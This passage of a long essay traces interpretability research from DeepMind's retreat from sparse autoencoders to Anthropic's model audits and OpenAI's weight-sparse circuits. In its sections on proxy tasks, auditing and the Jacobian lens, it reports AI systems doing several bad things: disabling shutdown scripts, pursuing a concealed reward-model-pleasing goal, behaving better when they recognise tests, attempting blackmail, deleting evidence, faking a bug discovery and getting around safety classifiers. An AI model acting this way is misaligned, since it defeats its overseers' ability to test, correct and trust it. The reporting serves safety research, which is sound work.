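The autoencoders had learned from ordinary text instead of real conversations, so the team trained them further on conversations. This closed only about half of the gap. The team also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. It did worse on new prompts than a probe trained on the original activations, so the autoencoder had lost some of the information about harmful intent.

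A latent for question marks did help the researchers notice the flaw in their data, which they fixed before making the comparison. Fixing it made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs, because the linear probe might otherwise have learned the flaw.

One reader thought the task was unfair because a linear probe trained on good labels for a human concept should find the best direction for that concept. The model may use a slightly different concept of harm, which an autoencoder might have found correctly. The reader suggested using latents to predict what the model would do, such as whether it would refuse. The objection is reasonable, and Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the autoencoder had missed a concept or the model had no single concept of harmful intent to find. Either possibility is a problem for someone auditing a model with a list of latents, because the best available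 entry for harmful intent would miss many of the cases.

### The decision to turn away from sparse autoencoders

Smith and colleagues wrote that these results were disheartening but would not alone have changed their plans. Other groups had reported similar failures using SAEs to remove knowledge from models or steer them. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes on a wide range of datasets and found that they rarely beat ordinary probes. The exceptions were mainly datasets with many wrong labels. Adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary probes brought no consistent improvement. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how the same researchers kept finding promising results for SAEs that disappeared when they looked harder for a good simple method to compare them with.

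Anthropic researchers had found that SAEs gave a slight advantage in detecting misuse related to biology, and another group had used them successfully on simple concepts, such as whether a piece of text is a regular expression (a search pattern in computer code). Smith and colleagues thought that a major advance should have produced more successes. They gave basic SAE research a lower priority for the time being and turned to other topics, such as models that reason at length and models deliberately trained to deceive. They also suspected that the field as a whole had invested too much in SAEs, though they expected to keep using them to explore puzzling behaviour.

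The Google DeepMind researchers no longer expected sparse autoencoders to find a canonical set of concepts, and were unsure whether one exists. They hoped that an approximate account of a model's computation might be enough for some important goals, including detecting a model that pretends to share its developers' aims.

### Faults in a method and the strength of its rivals

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disagreed about what the experiment had tested. Marks expected that even an autoencoder that broke activations down perfectly into understandable latents might not yield probes that worked better on new data. He distinguished two kinds of disappointing result:

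- An autoencoder reconstructs activations poorly, or its latents have no clear meaning. This counts against SAEs in particular.
- A simpler method turns out to do the same job. This makes the SAE's earlier success less impressive, and also suggests that people need interpretability for fewer tasks than they had thought.

Marks did not count a linear probe as interpretability if researchers use it only as a classifier, because nobody has to understand the direction it finds. By his reasoning, the probe's better performance than the autoencoder should lower expectations for interpretability in general. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the team had also changed its mind because autoencoders had failed at several other tasks and had known faults such as absorption and missing features. This person thought the size of the gap also mattered, since an autoencoder that had found the right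 concepts should have performed almost as well as the probe.

Marks's objection is convincing for the sparse probes, but it does not explain why the probe trained on the reconstruction did worse. That probe could use all the latents, so its worse performance came from the autoencoder, not from being restricted to a few latents.

In a later comment, Marks wrote that he had come to realise that many people, perhaps most, were excited about SAEs as a step towards enumerative safety, and he thought it was reasonable for them to be disappointed. He had never relied on that hope himself, and believed that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, rough versions of it should already be useful.

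The two sides also valued different uses of interpretability. Marks attributed only about 35% of its expected value to finding unanticipated problems, which was the main attraction of a complete list. He thought more of the value came from controlling a model's reasoning when no dataset isolates the part that people want to change. Suppose a classifier learns to recognise professions from biographies in which every nurse is a woman and every professor is a man. It may rely on gender, and the data contain no male nurses to correct it. Researchers who can identify the latents for gender can switch them off. Marks and his colleagues had done this in a similar case. He acknowledged, though, that deleting gendered words also worked well there, so the task had been easier than he thought.

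### Nanda on guarantees

Nanda (2025) argued in a May post, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, that no current line of research, including interpretability, would produce a highly reliable way to check the safety of systems much more intelligent than people. He was speaking for himself rather than for Google DeepMind. He still recommended investing in interpretability as one of several layers of defence.

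Suppose a probe misses 10% of a model's attempts to deceive, and a separate check of its written reasoning misses 20%. If the misses are independent, the two together miss only 2%. If every attempt that escapes the probe also escapes the other check, they still miss 10%, and the second check adds nothing. Combining checks can lower a risk a great deal, but it cannot show that a model never deceives anyone.

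Two months later, Nanda said in an interview recorded for the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had entered the field hoping to understand everything important in a model. He had been optimistic partly because he had earlier studied the weights of a small network trained to do modular addition and discovered an elegant algorithm in them. He still thought it had been right to find out how far this approach could go, but said the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out".

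He no longer expected anyone to be able to rule out deception in a model by arguing that the unexplained part was too small to hide it. That argument is very close to the one for enumerative safety. He was already pessimistic about enumerative safety in the 2023 dialogue with Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, and by 2025 he also doubted that researchers would fully understand models.

One of Nanda's reasons was that many small influences contribute to even a simple answer. When a model says that Michael Jordan played basketball, it probably looks up a fact about him. But the word "Jordan" may also make "basketball" more likely by itself, and so may the fact that basketball is a common sport, while other parts of the model keep the answer in English. A full explanation would have to include all of this. He expected that researchers would only ever get a noisy, partial list of a model's concepts.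 Even with a complete list, they would have to work out what each concept meant, and whether deception was a single concept or something that emerged from many simple rules.

Rob Wiblin, who hosted the interview, wrote in his introduction that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". Nanda himself was less pessimistic. He did not want the field to shrink, and said he had moved from seeing a low chance of an enormous benefit to seeing a high chance of a moderate one.

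### What the December announcement said about the evidence

In December 2025, the team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announcing that it had changed direction over the previous year. It had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working on problems that matter for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

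Some of the reasons it gives come from experiments:

- Superposition still makes features hard to separate, especially when a model spreads them across layers.
- Dictionaries leave an approximation error that shows no sign of disappearing. Larger dictionaries find new concepts in what smaller ones missed, which suggests that the error is not just interference.
- Self-repair makes it hard to tell what a component does by removing it.
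- Modern models sample their words at random, talk with users over many turns and call tools, all of which make their behaviour far more complicated to explain.
- Researchers can build models that are easier to understand, but the team saw no sign that this would become cheap enough for the most capable ones.

These reasons are not equally strong. The approximation error is the most direct evidence against a complete list, because several groups have measured it on different models. Self-repair is a strong argument against testing explanations by removing parts of a network, but researchers can also study a network without removing anything. The point about cost is a forecast about future methods. Together, the reasons show that existing methods are far from a full explanation, but they do not prove that one is impossible. The team said it could not rule out success with more time and investment.

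In a footnote, the team described a neural network as having some legible structure, which shows the main factors behind its behaviour, and a long tail of "increasingly messy and arcane heuristics" that also contribute to its performance. The team thought interpretability had succeeded by studying the legible structure and had made little progress on the rest. The team was willing to ignore the messy part or bound its influence, and accepted that its understanding would then be incomplete.

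Putting a useful bound on the messy part may be difficult. A researcher can ignore many small heuristics when describing typical behaviour if they mostly cancel out, but to show that the model never gives the wrong answer, the researcher has to prove that the heuristics cannot all act against the clear mechanism at once. Gross and colleagues had much the same problem with noise in very small networks.

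The team also says in the footnote that this picture was not decisive for its change of direction. In the post, it calls the apparent impact of the new approach its strongest argument, so strategic reasons mattered at least as much as the experiments.

### Time, skills and the next researcher

The team's strategy assumes that its main priority is for AGI to go well and that its work should pay off within about ten years. The team thinks AGI is likely enough to arrive in two to five years that it particularly values work that would be useful in that time. Someone confident that AGI is much further away would have less reason to hurry, though the team argues in its post that frequent feedback would speed up research even then.

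Another reason is comparative advantage. Interpretability researchers know how to work with a model's internals and test competing explanations of strange behaviour. These skills apply to many safety problems that do not require full understanding. There were more such problems to study in 2025 than before, because models had begun to show signs of scheming or to behave differently when they recognised a test. The post's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where a simple steering vector helped with a safety audit.

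The recommendation also concerns only how additional researchers should spend their time. The team calls ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several and says that the field should not abandon it. The team answers "Maybe?" to the question of whether it is just giving up, then accepts that, in a strictly technical sense, it is giving up on complete reverse-engineering. It also says it finds it hard to tell whether too many people were working towards that goal.

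These arguments could be right even if full reverse-engineering is possible. If it would take 20 years and AGI is five years away, a team that wants to influence AGI should work on something else. A researcher could also accept every experimental result in the post and still work on full understanding, because AGI might take longer or because somebody ought to try.

### Proxy tasks

The team wanted a better way to measure progress. It had spent 2024 trying to lower the reconstruction error of SAEs at a given level of sparsity, and later felt that it had learned little from this. A perfect reconstruction would have been excellent, but nobody knew what researchers could do with an error of 20% that they couldn't do with 25%.

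The post proposes that researchers work instead on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on current models that stand in for safety goals for future ones. For example, some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. The goal is to prevent this in future models, and the proxy task is to suppress it in a current one. The post recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and inventing new ones only if those fail.

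The team followed this advice when it studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. While solving a series of maths problems, the model learned that it would be shut down before it could finish them, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read the model's reasoning and found that it seemed confused about whether to finish the task or allow the shutdown, although its behaviour looked like self-preservation. When they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. They did not need to examine its activations. Palisade Research later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with this instruction, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

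A proxy can also mislead. The post's example is a lie detector that detects only explicit statements such as "I should lie now", and so does well on a benchmark but misses strategic deception. One commenter worried about a similar problem with a technique in which researchers write the start of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let the model continue. This works well on current models, but smarter ones may recognise the trick, so the commenter preferred to test methods on models trained to know about it. A defender of the post replied that such models were acceptable for testing one specific thing, but doubted that general discoveries about them would apply to real models.

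Proxy tasks are a poor fit for enumerative safety. They can show that a method finds a goal researchers planted or stops a behaviour they already know about, but not that a real model contains no dangerous circuit, because researchers would already have to know everything in the model to score that task. The post recommends judging ambitious work by its results on tasks as well, but by that standard a dictionary could get much closer to complete without appearing to improve.

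### Whether the goal was misguided from the start

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thought the team should have reached its conclusion years earlier. He and Laura Hiscott had argued in a May 2025 article, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, that large models are too complex for people to understand by tracing individual mechanisms, and that researchers should study their higher-level properties instead.

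Hendrycks commented on the December post that he had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of open problems in AI safety for this reason, and called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". He blamed a culture of hero worship around Chris Olah for the approach's long dominance. He deserves some credit for predicting the disappointment. But researchers learned about absorption, unstable dictionaries and persistent error by building dictionaries, and in 2021 nobody could have known how far the method would get.

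Christopher Potts, who studies language and AI at Stanford University, defended the field in August 2025 in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025). He answered sceptics in general and did not mention Hendrycks or Hiscott. One view he discussed is that as systems grow more complex, explanations of them must too, until the explanations are useless to people. He replied that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up on those.

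His comparison does not support the goal of full understanding, because biologists make progress without a complete account of any animal. Nanda used the same comparison in his interview to argue that partial understanding can be very useful. A model that browses the web or runs programs is also less of a closed system.

Potts acknowledged that he could not yet point to a case where interpretability had made AI safer. When a version of GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, OpenAI noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knew, circuit analysis had played no part. Potts wrote that if his own livelihood depended on assessing a model's risk, he would rely mainly on large teams trying to make it misbehave. He would still make a serious long-term investment in interpretability, because he expected behavioural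 tests to start failing as the stakes rose. He also advised the field to do more work outside AI safety, nearly the opposite of what Nanda's team recommended four months later.

### Science, engineering and persuasion

Richard Ngo, who had defended interpretability as basic science in 2023, objected to the team's reasoning on similar grounds in a comment on the December post. He argued that nobody can predict how the most important discoveries will be useful. Newton and Darwin, for example, could not have said how mechanics or evolution would change the world, least of all within ten years. Ngo thought researchers who choose projects by their expected impact are less likely to make such discoveries.

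He then complained more generally that AI safety researchers had become "marginalist", settling for modest improvements instead of trying to solve the problem. He later regretted the word, and added a note that this part of his comment was mainly about other work, which he considered less relevant to solving the problem than Nanda's. When pressed, he distinguished three kinds of work:

1. Work that mainly produces evidence to persuade politicians or company leaders.
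2. Engineering that tries to make models safer.
3. Science that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and whose success people could recognise in advance.

Ngo thought ambitious interpretability had been an attempt at science. Pragmatic interpretability was nominally engineering, but he feared it would drift towards persuasion. For example, a method that stops models from recognising tests could help developers correct a model's faults, or it could end up mainly producing alarming results for presentations.

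Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the March post, replied that most progress in the world comes from the approaches that Ngo called marginalist. He thought that methods such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe, though perhaps no one could know in advance that the problem was solved. He added that any action might do harm, but he expected this kind of work to reduce risk substantially overall. Ngo was much less sure whether most of it helped at all, and named interpretability as one of only two areas of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him.

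Enumerative safety was supposed to let developers know in advance whether a model was safe. Shah accepted that they might have to do without this knowledge, whereas Ngo thought they would then be depending on luck. Neither argued that existing interpretability methods could provide it.

Another commenter questioned whether curiosity was a good guide, since it had also driven much of the AI progress that now worried people. The post says that some of the field should do curiosity-driven research, and that the team disagreed about how much. David Bau, an interpretability researcher who gave feedback on the post, responded with an essay, *In Defense of Curiosity*. Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's work on GPT-4's latents, published a defence of the ambitious goal.

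### Was the retreat quiet?

In his comment, Hendrycks also thanked Nanda for writing the post and added, "Most people pivot quietly." The DeepMind team pivoted publicly, explaining its doubts about SAEs in March, and Nanda discussed the larger goal in a long interview that summer. In December, the team published its reasons in detail, and Nanda presented them in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

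Some of the change happened before the announcements. In the discussion of the March results, a researcher who had worked on the early experiments said they had since moved mostly to other topics. By December, the team had been changing direction for about a year. Another commenter had published a post almost a year earlier about leaving mechanistic interpretability for similar reasons.

Nobody can tell from these examples whether most people pivot quietly, because researchers who change topics without saying so leave little record of why. Enumerative safety received less attention than the wider goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* never mentions it by name, and Marks, who had never relied on the idea, was the one who raised it in the discussion of the March results.

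## 2025 and 2026: Anthropic turns from certification to auditing

Anthropic, where the argument for enumerative safety began, has not announced a change of approach as Google DeepMind did, but its work has changed. From 2025, its researchers used interpretability to look for faults in particular models and began to publish the results with each release.

### An MRI scan for AI

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the company's goals for a general audience in April 2025. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, compares the aim to an MRI scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". What he actually promises is more limited:

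- By 2027, Anthropic wants interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems".
- Within five to ten years, he would bet strongly on a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI.
- In the long run, he hopes for a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of issues, including tendencies to lie or seek power.

Elhage and colleagues' 2022 argument depended on the words "for every". Amodei instead writes "most" and "a high probability", so a scan that met his 2027 target could still miss a critical problem.

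Much of the earlier plan remains. Developers would still look inside a model for many kinds of danger at once, and do so before release, because a deceptive model's behaviour is poor evidence about the model. Amodei writes that the search for features continues. He even suggests that looking inside models might make it possible to block all jailbreaks, which would be a universal claim.

Amodei imagines that researchers know every concept and circuit in a model, asks "So what?", and answers with an experiment in finding faults. He doesn't argue that a complete list could certify a model, but he also never writes that Anthropic has given up this older aim. Some of the difference in wording may be because Elhage and colleagues were describing a distant hope, while Amodei was mostly setting targets.

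In a footnote, Amodei compares interpretability to a test set, data kept out of training so that researchers can check a model fairly. Developers should therefore hesitate to train a model against what interpretability scans find, and should avoid scanning it too often while adjusting its training. For example, a developer might keep retraining a model until a scan finds no fault. If the scan misses a certain fault 10% of the time, the misses are independent, and retraining never removes the fault, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten faulty versions will pass.

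### A model with a planted motive

The experiment that Amodei had in mind was an auditing game, which Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had reported in March 2025. Like the game that Olah's team played in 2019, it tested whether people could find a fault that someone had put there on purpose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how the red team trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku in two stages:

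1. The red team added invented documents to the training text. These discussed a fictional University of Oxford study of reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as liking recipes that include chocolate, but one was an aversion to advising users to see a doctor.
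2. The red team then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

The model's hidden goal was to get high scores from reward models, even at the user's expense. Some auditors could examine its internals, while others could study only its behaviour. Amodei reports that multiple teams found the problem, and that some of them used interpretability tools productively.

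Later experiments using AI agents as auditors give a better idea of how much sparse autoencoders contribute. In earlier work that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite, agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained without those documents. This raised the concern that the autoencoder was mainly a complicated way to search for incriminating text.

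Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then gave agents an autoencoder trained only on generic text, and it did not reliably help them in any setting. It had a latent for chocolate in recipes, but the agents' reports cited no latent for the idea of exploiting a reward model's biases. An agent could therefore notice one of the behaviors without learning what connected it to the others.

Ordinary text search did very well when agents could search only the first-stage documents. They often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately. When they could also search the second-stage data, they did worse, because they assumed the fault came from that data and spent most of their time on it. Text search would probably work less well in a real audit, since few faults come with a document that explains them.

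Like the game of 2019, this one supports the claim that auditors can find a planted fault, not that a model has none.

### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from the idea of a test

Anthropic carried out a similar investigation on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model, before releasing it later in 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report published with the model, says that, to Anthropic's knowledge, this was the first such audit of a leading language model.

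The audit began by comparing an early version of the model with the final one. Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a version from partway through the model's later training, then compared how active its latents were in the early and final versions. On tests for misbehaviour, the ten latents whose activity had risen most included several for fake or fictional content. The same lists included latents for fragments of words and for colons in a data format, so people still had to decide which entries mattered.

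This is close to the old hope of finding "unknown unknowns", because nobody had to choose a concept before the search. But the researchers had a second clue, since the model had also begun to write more often during training that it was being tested.

The main experiment used 100 invented scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not misbehave in any of them, but in over 80% it wrote that the situation looked like a test. Its good behaviour might therefore have depended on recognising the test.

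To find out, the researchers weakened the model's representation of being tested. They used 14 directions, of which ten were latents from the autoencoder and four were steering vectors calculated from pairs of sentences. For one vector, they took the activations for a sentence saying that the assistant is being tested and subtracted those for a sentence saying that it is talking to a user. They then pushed the model's activations away from one direction at a time and ran the scenarios again.

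| Test | Responses that mention being tested, before steering | Misaligned actions before steering | Misaligned actions after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tempting scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Chances to commit financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The highest misbehaviour rate in the tempting scenarios was 8–9%, and most steering directions produced rates between 0% and 5%. The older Claude Sonnet 4, without steering, misbehaved in about 11% of those scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage tests. Anthropic concluded that the new model's recognition of tests explained some of its improvement but not all of it.

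Steering may itself cause misbehaviour, since a strong push in any direction can disrupt a model. The researchers checked this by steering with ten random latents at the same strength as the others. None of them produced a misaligned action. This is good evidence that the effect depends on the direction, but two other explanations remain:

- The directions might combine the idea of a test with ethical restraint, so that suppressing one also suppresses the other. Anthropic thought this unlikely, because the pairs of sentences mention nothing good or bad, but could not definitively rule it out.
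- Steering might have damaged the model's reasoning. In one case, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual even for models that misbehave without steering.

The 8–9% figure is also the highest of 14 results, so chance may have inflated it. Even if it were the only result, eight misaligned actions in 100 would be compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 15%. The comparison with Claude Sonnet 4's 11% on these scenarios is therefore weak, though the difference in the sabotage tests is much larger.

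The experiment supports the claim that a score of 0% made the model look somewhat safer than it was. Similarly, Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research could not rule out that the low rates of deception in its own tests were partly due to the model recognising that it was being tested. Neither result measures how often the model misbehaves in real use, where the situations are different.

Anthropic also found no latents related to deception or secrecy among those that had changed most. Enumerative safety would require a complete list of features to support that result. The researchers had one dictionary for one layer, and they wrote that their experiments were "far from airtight". They could also steer the model without a dictionary, using some of the vectors that came from pairs of sentences.

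### Interpretability in the system cards of 2026

This kind of work soon became routine. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic monitored latents in cases where the model had deceived by omission, and again weakened the model's representation of being tested. In its February 2026 work on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described latents and attribution graphs as "practical tools for investigating model behavior". It also used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

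The April audit of Claude Mythos Preview used a dictionary with latents for some of the dangers that enumerative safety was meant to find. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside guide to the methods, lists latents labelled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Researchers picked out the important latents using gradient attributions, which estimate how much each latent contributes to the output. This can reveal a motive behind an action that someone has already noticed, even if the dictionary is incomplete, but it reveals nothing about actions that nobody has examined.

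Later that month, the steering experiment had a more worrying result in Claude Opus 4.7, where suppressing the model's representation of being tested increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in earlier models. According to a summary on the website allthings.how, Anthropic wrote that the finding needed further work and had not fully resolved it before release. The interpretability work gave reason to doubt the behavioural tests, but it did not settle whether to release the model.

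A critic of the next system card thought Anthropic was still too confident. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card* argues that the company underestimated how often the model recognised tests, and that monitoring the model's written reasoning misses anything it does not write down. The critic added that none of this shows the model is unsafe.

In July, Anthropic judged the overall alignment risk from Claude Opus 5 to be very low. The summary in the model's *System Card* (2026) bases its account of the model's alignment mainly on behavioural tests and monitoring of use inside the company. The analysis of the model's internals appears under the heading "Reliability of this assessment". This placement fits how Anthropic had used such analysis since Claude Sonnet 4.5, to check whether other evidence could be trusted.

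The monitoring caught occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to use a service without permission. These occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, which could still mean up to 100,000 cases in a billion responses.

### Describing activations in words

Latents and attribution graphs take a long time to interpret. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a public summary of the work by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the company wrote that these tools "don't speak for themselves". The new method describes an activation in ordinary English instead, with two language models that both start as copies of the model under study:

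1. The first model, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a short description z.
2. The second model, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation.
3. Training adjusts both to reduce the error ‖h − R(z)‖², where R(z) is the reconstructor's output.

A verbalizer can describe an activation with any sentence, whereas a sparse autoencoder is limited to a fixed list of entries. In the Claude models studied, the descriptions preserved 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

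The method helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. Researchers then searched the training data and found questions translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. They could therefore confirm the fault without relying on the descriptions.

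It also did well on the auditing game. Agents with a verbalizer could discover the model's secret goal without seeing any of its training data, because some descriptions mentioned known biases of reward models. But a verbalizer trained on a later layer did not mention reward models, so an auditor who chose that layer would have missed the clue. The researchers had also changed the scoring rules after finding that the old ones gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals.

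In both cases, the method found an explanation that nobody had thought to ask about. This was one thing researchers hoped to achieve by listing every feature, but without such a list, the method cannot support a universal claim.

### Descriptions that are partly invented

The verbalizer's descriptions often contain false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, a description might name a chronicle or king that the text never mentions. The general topic is more reliable than the details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise people to read for themes and to confirm important findings by another method.

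The training requires a description to be useful to the reconstructor, but not to be true. Deleting a true claim damages the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to establish whether a particular claim is true. The verbalizer also learned its style from summaries in which another Claude model guessed what a language model might be thinking about. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

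These checks all concern the text that the model was reading, which people can look up. The researchers had no such record of whether a model "suspects a test", so they checked those claims indirectly, by comparing conditions that should make a model more or less suspicious. The descriptions changed in the expected direction. On ten of 16 sets of tests, more than 5% of responses produced a description that mentioned being tested. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested in writing.

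The percentages mean little on their own, because a response counted if any one of 50 sampled descriptions mentioned a test. If each description had a 0.1% chance of mentioning one by mistake, about 5% of responses would count even if the model suspected nothing. The researchers recommend using the percentages only to compare conditions.

They also rewrote descriptions to see whether this would change what the model did. In one experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the model could see that even numbers earned a reward, and it usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did without steering or with a random vector. This suggests that, at least in this case, the description had captured something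 the model was using.

*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a critical blog post, also objects that if developers rewarded models for activations with harmless descriptions, models might learn to produce such activations instead of becoming safer. Amodei described the same danger with his comparison to a test set.

The computation required also limits what the method can cover. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 5,000-token response at one layer would take 2.5 million. A model may also be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention hidden triggers for backdoors as a possible example, and these are among the most important dangers to find. The descriptions can suggest that a fault exists and where to look for it, but finding no alarming descriptions is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

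### A complete list of words

In July, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) took a more mechanical approach in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which tokens an activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text. They measured how small changes to a layer's activations affect the final layer and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. This gives a direction for every token in the model's vocabulary.

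To read an activation, they take its dot product with each token's direction and look at the tokens with the highest scores. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the direction for "fake" is (0.8, 0.6) while the direction for "recipe" is (−0.6, 0.8). An activation of (2, 1) scores 2.2 for "fake" and −0.4 for "recipe". The real method also rescales the result. *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the work, reproduces a small example on an open model.

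In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a program, then decided to plant one and report it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the readout as the model changed its plan, and "fake" appeared before the model wrote anything about deception.

The researchers also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 again, using six versions of a scenario in which the model learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When they removed the directions for 28 tokens such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", the share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%). In most of the other runs, it still refused on ethical grounds. The result supports the earlier finding with a different method, but on the same model and with only one kind of temptation.

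Unlike sparse autoencoders, the lens provides a complete list of directions, each with a label. But the list covers only the vocabulary, and most of the model's features lie outside the space these directions describe. An auditor could check every token and still miss a plan whose main idea has no one-token name. Gurnee and colleagues also found that a model can carry out well-practised computations without using this space, so a harmful habit might never show up there. They were not comfortable claiming that monitoring the space would be sufficient, or that every sophisticated plan must pass through it.

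They describe the lens as a useful addition to an auditor's tools, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe theirs as a complement to existing methods. Neither Olah nor his team appears to have said publicly in 2026 whether a complete list of features is still a goal.

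## November 2025 to December 2026: Researchers who still aim at full understanding

When Google DeepMind's team gave up on complete reverse-engineering, it said others should continue, and several groups did. They worked on networks far smaller than Claude or Gemini, hoping to understand those completely before moving on to larger ones.

### Training a network with few connections

In November 2025, OpenAI researchers described language models they had trained to be easier to understand. Elhage and colleagues had considered this approach in 2022, and Bricken and colleagues had found that limiting how many neurons are active does not give each neuron a single meaning. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited the connections between neurons instead. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, almost all the weights are nonzero. If each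 neuron can have only a few connections, the network can less easily spread one concept over many neurons.

The OpenAI team trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until only about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code, and looked for the circuit behind each:

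1. They treated every neuron as a node, along with every channel (a single number that an attention head or the residual stream carries). Every nonzero weight was a connection.
2. A search procedure switched off as many nodes as it could while the model still did the task. Switching off a node meant fixing it at its average value over the training data.
3. As a further check, they switched off only the nodes in the circuit and left everything else running. The model then did much worse.

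Each circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. At any given loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall performance. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they would need some form of causal scrubbing to be fully confident in the circuits they found.

### Closing quotation marks and counting brackets

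Quoted text in Python must end with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for predicting the closing mark has 12 nodes and nine connections. Near the start of the network, a "quote detector" neuron is active on opening marks of both kinds, while a "quote type" neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching mark.

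Suppose, with invented numbers, that the detector's value is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at each of 20 other tokens. Attention weights each token by e raised to this value, so the mark has a weight of about 148 and the other tokens have a weight of 1 each. The mark therefore gets 148/168, or 88%, of the attention. If the type neuron is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single one and 0 for other tokens, the head outputs 0.88 or −0.88, and the sign determines the answer.

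The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses only nine of them. Some nodes also respond to other things in the training data. The explanation is therefore nearly complete for this task, but not for everything these neurons do.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. This suggested two ways to make the model fail. Two opening brackets would average 0.2 over ten tokens but only 0.05 over 40, so the model should close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two. Unmatched brackets in a comment before a simple list should cause the opposite error. Both attacks worked on the full model, and lengthening the list also worked on dense models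 of similar ability.

Like the hand-built copy of the curve detectors in InceptionV1, these predictions are better evidence of understanding than a high score on the original task. They also show how understanding can help with safety without certifying anything. The researchers learned where the model would fail, which tests on short lists would have missed.

But they chose the three circuits they studied closely because these looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Their account of the bracket circuit also leaves out 59 less important nodes, which have another 1,217 connections.

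### The cost, and bridges to ordinary models

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. Making a model sparser also makes it less capable. A larger model can be both more capable and easier to interpret, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Better methods could reduce the computation needed, but the team does not expect weight-sparse models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI's summary for the public, calls the work "a very ambitious bet".

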